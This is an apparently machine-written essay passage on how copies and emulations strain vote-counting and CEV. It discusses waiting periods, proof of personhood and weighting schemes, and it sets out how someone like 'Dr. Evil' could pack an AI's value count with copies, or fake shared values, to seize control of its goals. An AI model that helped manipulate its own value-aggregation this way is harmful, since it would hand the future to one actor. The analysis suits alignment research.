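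A waiting period would prevent some abuses. Robo-Elon couldn't look at the polls in October and then make as many supporters as he needed. He also couldn't rent computers for a single day, because he would have to keep a million people running for seven years, more than 2,500 times as long. The other voters would also have warning. If elections come every four years, at least one, and usually two, will take place before the copies can vote, so people who don't want the copies to decide elections can change the law while they still have a majority.

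But if the copies can earn their own living, Robo-Elon can wait at no cost. If he makes another million copies every year, then after the first seven years he gains a million voters a year, the same as he would without the rule.

Schwitzgebel also considers letting each person duplicate only once a year, and notes that the population could still grow a thousandfold in a decade. The table combines this limit with a seven-year wait and assumes that Robo-Elon and all his copies duplicate whenever the law allows.

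| Years since he began | Robo-Elons alive | Robo-Elons who can vote |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 8 |
| 20 | 1 million | 8,192 |
| 27 | 134 million | 1 million |
| 33 | 8.6 billion | 67 million |

Under the annual limit, Robo-Elon needs 20 years to reach a million, rather than an afternoon. Because of the wait, only one in 128 Robo-Elons can vote at any given time, but the number who can vote still doubles every year. A limit on each person would also do little against a large movement, because a million people who agreed could become two million in a year.

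The law would have to specify whether the seven years are measured in calendar time or in experience. Hanson expects emulations to typically run at 1,000 times human speed, so seven years of experience would take about two and a half days and hardly delay anyone. Seven calendar years would feel like 7,000, and Hanson thinks emulations will have to retire within a few centuries of experience, as their minds become too inflexible to compete. Many would therefore spend their whole careers without a vote. In his scenario, most emulations are temporary copies who end after a short task, often about an hour long, so a waiting period could lawfully leave most of the population without a vote.

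Some of Armstrong's readers hoped that waiting would give copies time to become different people. One doubted it, because people could design emulations that didn't diverge and would have an incentive to. Another warned that if the government decided how copies must differ so that they voted differently, it might as well set the policy itself. Another suggestion was to give copies the vote once they had shown that they shared the rest of the population's values, but this would admit copies who could fake those values and exclude those who honestly disagreed.

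Schwitzgebel mentions a more drastic solution, designing AI people so that reproduction takes them about as much time and effort as it takes humans. These AI people would then fit existing institutions, though they might find the restriction needless. The restriction would be hard to impose on emulations, because anyone with an emulation's file and a computer could start another copy.

### Splitting to vote and merging afterwards

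Schwitzgebel (2015), in *how robots and monsters might break*, imagined a *fission-fusion monster*, a being that can split and merge at will. It might repeat Zaire's trick with the pie on a larger scale by splitting into a million, claiming a vote and a cookie from the state for each copy, and then reuniting. He argues that equal rights presuppose individuals who are countable and stable over time.

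Nobody in this example has lied to the officials. On election day there really are a million minds, and any of them could change their opinion before voting. But their million votes help to choose a government that only one of them will live under. The state could later charge that person for the cookies, but if the ballot was secret, it couldn't identify the votes to cancel them.

One of Armstrong's readers pointed out that a waiting period would at least stop people from multiplying just before an election and merging just after it. Officials would still need a rule for copies who waited seven years, voted and then merged. If a million copies merged and the merged person kept all their votes, one citizen would have a million votes. If she kept only one, and had to wait another seven years after any new split, the copies would have a strong reason never to merge. Under that rule, two married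 emulations who wanted to become one mind would also have to give up a vote.

Copies could effectively merge and still avoid the penalty. They might share their memories every evening but continue to run separately, each with a vote. Officials who wanted to punish merging would have to say how much sharing counted as a merger. Schwitzgebel notes that AI systems with overlapping parts would be a further challenge.

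### Proof that a voter is real

*Proof of personhood* refers to methods of checking that each account belongs to a real person who has no other account. Officials might scan everyone's irises and look for repeats. They might also ask all voters to turn up in person at the same hour, since nobody can be in two rooms at once.

These methods work because a fake identity has either no mind behind it or a mind that is also behind another account. A real copy has a mind of its own, so it passes. Suppose the two Bens from the valley turn up at noon in different rooms. Each holds a conversation that the other can't hear, and each could vote against the other. An official who concludes that there are two real voters is right. But the official can't determine by examining either Ben whether two people who were one person last week should have two votes.

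Some checks would make the two Bens look like one voter. Suppose voters identify themselves with a secret key, and Ben memorised his before he was copied. Both Bens know the key, but only the first to use it can vote. Ben gains no extra vote by copying himself, but Ben 2 may be unable to vote even after a year among the trees has changed his mind. Officials who choose between the rooms and the key are therefore also choosing how to count copies, even if they don't realise it.

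Emulations would also make ordinary fraud easier. An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed could hold about 1,000 conversations at human speed by switching between them, and so pass for 1,000 people. To detect this, officials would need to know how many emulations were running on the computers behind those conversations.

Hanson expects that emulations will usually be able to verify whom they are dealing with and will want reliable records of their copy history. Officials could use these records to work out who was a copy of whom. They could then enforce a waiting period or make copies share a vote, but they would still have to decide which was fair.

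### The next election

Schwitzgebel doubts that society will have good policies for such cases before it has gone through "a history of regrettable mistakes". An electorate can survive some mistakes. If Robo-Elon's copies swing one election, other people have four years to find out what happened and campaign for a tighter limit on copying before the next one. The copies may also change their minds after living under the government they chose.

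This kind of correction fails if the copies win by a large enough margin to rewrite the rules. Their government could abolish the waiting period and give its supporters cheap hardware, making their second victory easier than the first. Democracy would then lose the last feature Armstrong lists, that no group holds power indefinitely.

With CEV, the first count may already have that effect, because the people the AI counts at the start choose what replaces the initial dynamic. Anyone still in a waiting period at that point would need those people's permission to join. Someone who splits to win elections has to do it every few years, against opponents who have seen the trick before, whereas splitting once might be enough to influence CEV.

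A fee or a seven-year delay that kept elections reasonably honest might not discourage someone from copying themselves if they knew when the AI would count people, since the gain would also be permanent.

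## Whether a whole population should be counted at all

Since copying oneself before CEV starts could bring a permanent gain, the programmers might ask whether the AI should count everybody. Yudkowsky gave several reasons for weighting all living humans equally, but he did not discuss copies when he gave them.

### The case for equal weight

One reason to count everyone is fairness. On Arbital, Yudkowsky asks what programmers would do if they were trying not to be jerks. A programmer who gave everyone a volcano lair because she loved volcano lairs wouldn't be selfish, but she would be a jerk to people who didn't want one. If she extrapolated only her friends' volitions, she would be a jerk to everybody else. He thinks extrapolating everyone's volitions and acting where they agree is about the least jerkish thing she could do.

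This tells programmers not to take extra weight for themselves. But suppose Grace, who works on the AI, turns down a larger vote and then makes 8 billion copies of herself the night before the launch. Each copy has the same vote as anyone else, but together they have about half of all votes, a share Grace would have been ashamed to write into the code. Anyone who objects must think that fairness also concerns a person's total influence, or how they came by it. The copies could reply that they never asked Grace to make them and that they have as much at stake as their neighbours.

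Yudkowsky also wants a rule that people can agree on before anyone knows the result. He compares it to a dispute between two scientists, Millikan and Nannikan, whose figures for the mass of the electron differ by a factor of a million. Neither will let the other program his figure into an AI, but both might let the AI work out the answer from the evidence. Similarly, Alice and Bob may expect their extrapolated wishes to differ and still agree to extrapolate everyone, because neither could persuade Carol to accept the wishes of only one of them.

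Copying weakens this agreement because Bob may own a data centre and know that he will benefit. It is as if the scientists had agreed to settle the matter by a vote of laboratories, and Nannikan could open a thousand overnight. Alice and Carol would want a clause about copies, but they would have to defend whichever clause they chose against the people it left out, as they would with a cut-off date.

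The last reason is to avoid giving people a motive to fight over the AI. In 2004, Yudkowsky wondered whether careful projects that wanted to avoid such a fight would have anything left to fight over, and said he didn't know. If everyone knows that the AI will count heads, they still have at least the number of copies to compete over.

Suppose two blocs of 4 billion people each want incompatible futures. Each bloc values complete control at $100 trillion and a partial share in proportion. A copy costs $1,000. With no copies, each bloc has half the weight. If only one bloc makes copies, and it makes 12 billion, its share rises to 80% and it comes out $18 trillion ahead after paying for the copies.

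The other bloc will respond. If the first makes x billion copies and the second makes y billion, the first bloc's net gain in trillions of dollars is

100(4 + x)/(8 + x + y) − x

Each bloc keeps copying until another copy would cost more than the bloc would gain from it. When both do this, they stop where 100/(4(4 + x)) = 1, so x and y are both 21. By then the blocs have spent $42 trillion between them to create 42 billion people for their votes, and each bloc still has half the weight.

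### One person who cares about others

Alex Mennen, a commenter on *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit*, proposed that a programmer have the AI follow the programmer's own extrapolated wishes. Mennen argued that anyone inclined to consult all of humanity must already care what other people want, so the AI would take those people into account anyway. Mennen expected nearly the same result as CEV in ordinary cases and a better one in cases like Dr. Evil's.

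Vladimir Nesov similarly asked why anyone would combine everybody's preferences except under pressure. An AI that followed one person's wishes would fully meet any obligation that person feels to others, including the dead and future generations.

Dr. Evil gains nothing by copying himself under this proposal, because the AI reads only one mind. His copies get only as much consideration as the person whose mind is read would want to give them. The programmers also don't have to decide how much a copy should count. One reader suggested that a programmer could tell the AI to work out what goals they would have designed after years of work, instead of spending those years designing them. The programmer's extrapolated self could take as long as it needed to work on the problem of copies.

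The commenter Roko doubted that the result would be close to CEV's, because nobody knows how much people's extrapolated wishes would disagree. He imagined a fundamentalist called Bob who wants the AI to build hell and throw Mennen into it. Mennen replied that most fundamentalists would not want anyone to build a hell that didn't already exist, and that he wanted people to get their wishes only where they didn't conflict much with other people's. He then asked what Roko would do if a vast majority wanted to torture a minority forever. Roko would also use his own wishes, so they disagreed only about how different the two results would usually be.

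*CEV*, a utilitarian critique of the proposal, illustrates how much the outcome might depend on whose wishes are counted. It argues that CEV could do harm by making it less likely that an AI turns everything into paperclips, since a future of paperclips might contain far less suffering than one that humanity chose. If the programmers picked one person for their deep concern about suffering, that person's wishes might lead to a future in which humanity does not survive.

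Still, the possibility of copying strengthens Mennen's case. Suppose Carol values the outcome of an honest count at 0.9, of following one decent stranger's wishes at 0.7, and of a count that Dr. Evil has packed with copies at 0. She should prefer the stranger if she thinks the chance that he packs the count is above 22%. But she would have to trust whoever chose the stranger, and everyone else would have a reason to propose themselves.

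### Other people's minds as evidence

Nesov also gave a reason to consult other people even if the AI is meant to serve only one person. He compared people to calculators that each make different errors. If he wants to know what is worth valuing, he may learn more by examining many minds than just his own.

On this view, a new copy adds almost nothing, as in an election meant to find the truth. Suppose n people make errors of the same typical size, and the correlation between any two people's errors is s. Averaging their answers is as accurate as averaging the answers of n/(1 + (n − 1)s) people whose errors are independent. The same formula gives a group's total weight under the similarity discount, but here s measures how far people share mistakes.

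The corrected similarity discount also fits this purpose, because its equations give the weights that make the combined answer most accurate, apart from a common scaling factor. Even the moderate woman's negative weight, which would be outrageous in an election, makes sense here. Her mistakes overlap with those of all three others, so subtracting part of her answer cancels some of theirs.

But the argument works only if everyone is trying to calculate the same thing. If Roko is right that people's wishes might differ even after extrapolation, a believer's answer is not an error-prone estimate of an atheist's values. An AI that served only the atheist would then have no reason to give the believer's answer any weight, except to the extent that the atheist cared about her.

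The commenter Mitchell_Porter thought the AI might need to examine only a few people. He pointed out that the C in CEV stands for "Coherent, not Collective". The AI would study how human brains make decisions in general, then idealise that process using standards already implicit in it. Copies of Dr. Evil would add nothing, because their brains work the same way as his.

Another commenter, Oscar_Cunningham, asked whether the result would depend on everyone's preferences. If it did, the AI would still have to find out what they were. How human brains generally work might explain why nearly everybody objects to torture, but Ann and Ben have the same kind of brain and still disagree about the valley. The AI would have to count people to learn how many side with each of them.

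### A chosen group

A middle option is to extrapolate the volition of a small group. *In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic* suggests Nobel Prize winners, perhaps excluding Peace Prize winners, and compares this group with all of humanity on six criteria: how naturally people would settle on the choice, practicality, safety, the quality of the resulting values, the chance of getting any result, and fairness.

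The author grants that "everyone" is the more natural choice, but thinks scanning billions of brains might be unaffordable, and some people would refuse. A small group with similar values would also be more likely to agree on something. The author answers the objection that choosing a small group disenfranchises everybody else by arguing that disenfranchisement matters very little compared with the joy and suffering at stake.

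A closed list of 300 laureates would keep out Dr. Evil's copies, provided he was not a laureate himself. But each laureate would have as much weight as about 27 million people would have if all 8 billion people were counted, so there would be far more reason to bribe, threaten or convert them. The author concedes that the laureates might all come under the influence of one person or ideology. If a laureate had been copied, somebody would also have to decide which copy was on the list.

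Commenters questioned the choice of laureates. One pointed out that laureates differ from other people mainly in intelligence, which extrapolation would give everyone, and saw no reason to think that great scientists were unusually good. Another imagined aliens who ask every human to name a spokesman for human morality, without conferring, and kill everyone who doesn't name the winner. Several readers said they would name the Pope, though at least one of them doubted that he himself would want to live in a world based on the Pope's extrapolated wishes. People may therefore converge on a choice that few of them think is good.

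Choosing the group by lottery would save most of the scanning and avoid favouring scientists. But if Dr. Evil's trillion copies could enter, they would win about 992 of every 1,000 places.

Yudkowsky opposed giving more weight to people whom the programmers considered wise and kind, which he called "taking over the world by proxy". He added that if humanity's best people weren't good enough, the AI would have to extrapolate them further, and he saw no reason not to extrapolate everyone instead. The case for laureates rests on its author's confidence in their own judgment. That author would want al-Qaeda's programmers to use all of humanity instead of their own heroes, but those programmers would be just as confident in theirs.

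A larger group is safer than one person only if most people are decent. The author rejects extrapolating one person because that person might be a psychopath, a risk that shrinks as the group grows. But Yudkowsky worried that perhaps only 20% of people would be nice after extrapolation. In that case, one person chosen at random would have a 20% chance of being nice, while a random group of 100 would have almost no chance of a nice majority.

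A small group could instead set only the weights, as in JGWeissman's plan to consult moral philosophers. He would let the institute building the AI choose the philosophers, since a small group has to design the AI anyway. But the philosophers might conclude, after extrapolation, that every copy deserves a full vote, which would give Dr. Evil control of the world.

### Weight according to influence

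In the reader's comment beneath the Arbital article, one rival weighting comes from Carol, who is rich in this version and wants people weighted by their current influence in the world. The commenter doesn't endorse her rule but suggests a related one. If the purpose of not being a jerk is to make people cooperate, the AI could give each person enough influence to remove any incentive to defect. Equal weight would drastically reduce the influence of nearly every researcher, investor and regulator.

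Weighting by wealth, unlike a head count, would keep people from gaining weight merely by copying themselves. If Elsa had $1 million and split it among 1,000 copies, each would have $1,000, and their total weight would not change. The programmers would not need to know whether the copies were one individual or 1,000. The copies might later earn more, but they would gain weight no faster than other people who earned as much.

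The obvious objection is that this entrenches the powerful. Someone with $100 billion would have as much weight as 10 million people with $10,000 each, and infants and uncontacted tribes would have almost none. Fortunes can shrink through taxes, bad investments or division among heirs, but if the AI weighted people by their current wealth, the influence of the rich might last as long as the future the AI shaped.

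Another problem with giving people enough influence to stop them from defecting is that it rewards threats. A general who could bomb the computers would get more influence than a nurse who couldn't.

It may also leave much of the outcome unsettled. Suppose three factions each have a one-third chance of winning a war that would destroy half of everything. Each can expect a sixth of the present total from fighting, so the AI can satisfy all three with half of the total. The programmers would still need a rule for dividing the rest. If they divided it by head count, Dr. Evil's trillion copies would get 99.2% of it, and if they divided it by influence, they would reward the powerful twice.

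Some people expect the AI to create so much wealth that these shares will hardly matter. The commenter agrees, to the extent that people just want happy, normal lives. But many people also have wishes about the world as a whole, and satisfying one of these wishes takes resources that could have gone to another. These impersonal preferences also make it worthwhile for people to copy themselves.

### The contributors' veto

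Yudkowsky has a safeguard that keeps everybody in the count. He designed it for what he calls the "selfish bastards" problem. Perhaps 90% of people, even after extrapolation, would let others own artificial people as slaves, so long as they were among the owners themselves. On Arbital he suggests the following procedure:

1. The AI extrapolates everyone and works out what CEV would do.
2. It extrapolates the people who contributed to the project, weighted by their contributions, and lets them accept or reject the whole result.
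3. If they reject it, the AI extrapolates everyone again but drops any volition that would disregard other people's wishes and welfare if it had unchecked power.
4. The contributors accept or reject the new result. If they reject it, the AI shuts down safely.

The contributors can't amend anything and can only choose among at most three outcomes. This gives them no more than the 1.6 bits of influence that Yudkowsky would allow programmers who tried three different populations. They must judge each result without considering whether they might like the next one better, and reject it only if it is too horrible to allow. Yudkowsky sees poetic justice in the third step, because someone who would override everybody else can't fairly complain when the programmers leave him out.

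The procedure works well against a thoroughly ruthless Dr. Evil. The contributors reject the future his trillion copies want, the AI excludes all the copies for the same fault, and the other 8 billion people decide. Nobody has to prove that he copied himself or work out how many individuals the copies are.

A slightly kinder Dr. Evil might pass the test. Nesov thought even the most twisted person would leave part of the universe to everyone else, so the programmers would have to decide how much concern for others was enough. The AI might instead drop only the ruthless portions of a volition, as Yudkowsky's wording suggests. If it kept 1% of each Dr. Evil's volition, the copies together would have the weight of 10 billion people, or 56% of the total.

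The procedure protects even less against a well-meaning copier. A conservationist who respects everyone's wishes could make 72 billion copies of herself to save the forests, giving her copies 90% of the weight. The contributors may accept the result, since a heavily forested future is not horrible. If they reject it, all her copies stay in the second count, because the third step removes people for bad character and hers is good.

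Yudkowsky also considered letting one trusted person inspect the outcome and answer yes or no. That person might sit in a room with explosives that would go off if the answer was no, so that the programmers couldn't learn anything more and adjust the AI to suit themselves. But a future can horrify someone without being bad. Yudkowsky imagines ancient Greeks recoiling from the result of their own CEV because it contained no glorious deaths in battle. A modern judge might likewise reject a good future, and yet approve the conservationist's forests.

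### Preference utilitarianism

Dai thought the problem lay in the theory behind CEV and not only in its rules, so he offered the story as evidence against preference utilitarianism, which he considered CEV's main philosophical basis. When a reader suggested he should also have offered a solution, he replied that he increasingly suspected the theory was seriously wrong.

The commenter wuwei objected that CEV is a procedure for finding out what people would want on reflection, not a first-order ethical theory, which says which acts or outcomes are right. Preference utilitarianism is the sort of theory that CEV might produce. Dai agreed that the two were different but pointed to two principles they shared, both of which Dr. Evil exploits: give people what they want instead of what you think is good for them, and give each individual equal weight.

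Wuwei's distinction is correct, but it doesn't protect CEV, because the AI still has to decide how to weight people before it can find out which theory they would accept.

Shulman pointed out that hedonic utilitarianism, which aims for as much happiness as possible, has a similar problem, as does any method that has to count people. If so, the example is evidence against much more than preference utilitarianism.

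The two theories do differ about impersonal wishes. A hedonic utilitarian may have a reason to keep a trillion Dr. Evils happy, but their wish for a world full of cathedrals gives her a reason to build them only to the extent that this would make the Dr. Evils happy. A preference utilitarian who counts every copy has to treat a trillion identical wishes for cathedrals as a trillion reasons to build them, even if none of the copies will ever see one. Dai's example is therefore a bigger problem for preference utilitarianism than for hedonic utilitarianism when the wishes are impersonal.

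One way to test Dai's conclusion is to replace the copies with a trillion unrelated people who happen to agree with Dr. Evil. If someone thinks these strangers should prevail but the copies should not, their objection is to how the AI counts copies, and a preference utilitarian could accept it without giving up her theory. If they think the strangers should lose as well, their objection is to preference utilitarianism and doesn't depend on copying.

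A preference utilitarian can also think it wrong to make the copies. Scott Alexander, another commenter, accepted that the copies' wishes would matter most once they existed, but thought that letting Dr. Evil make them would be bad because everybody else would lose. These views are consistent, just as parents may be wrong to have a fourteenth child they can't afford and still have a duty to feed that child.

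Extrapolating only one person does not necessarily avoid the problem either. Mennen accepted that if that person was a true preference utilitarian, the AI would follow preference utilitarianism, which would require it to count the copies.

### Whether anyone can count people

One commenter on *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit* went further, arguing that any ethical theory that depends on "counting people" appears doomed. In the future, minds may constantly fork, merge and disappear. Computers could save memory by letting two copies share stored data until one of them changed something, then duplicating only the part that changed. The commenter thought it would make little sense to attach great ethical importance to the number of individuals.

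Another commenter, Vladimir_M, suggested that the idea of an individual might be incoherent even for ordinary people. A brain may contain many agents competing for control, and a person's special concern for their future self may be only an evolved preference. A third commenter, mattnewport, thought identity depended on how closely the interests of a thing's parts were aligned, which would put cells, people, families and nations on a continuous scale.

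The commenter red75 replied that many ethical questions would remain, such as whether people may merge with a copy by force or use an unconscious copy as a slave. Voting might become meaningless, but that would be no reason to abandon ethics altogether.

Many duties don't depend on how many people there are. An operator can know that he shouldn't delete one of the Elsas against her will without knowing whether there are seven or 7,000. But he needs a number if he has to divide something among them or add up their votes. Giving each person a separate wish instead of combining everyone's would still require a count, because an AI that divided the universe equally among them would have to know how many parts to make. Yudkowsky also objected to starting with separate wishes because people could not then go back and redesign the whole arrangement, whereas a collective arrangement could later give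 them separate wishes.

The number of people also doesn't have to be exact, or even whole. Douglas_Knight, another commenter, thought the number was a matter of fact but not an integer. If the world contained 8 billion ordinary people and a million half-merged pairs of copies, counting each pair as two people instead of one would change the total by about one part in 8,000, and an election could still work with that much uncertainty.

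Dr. Evil's trillion copies are different because the doubtful cases far outnumber everybody else. Depending on how the AI counts them, his share of the weight could be anything from one part in 8 billion to 99.2%.
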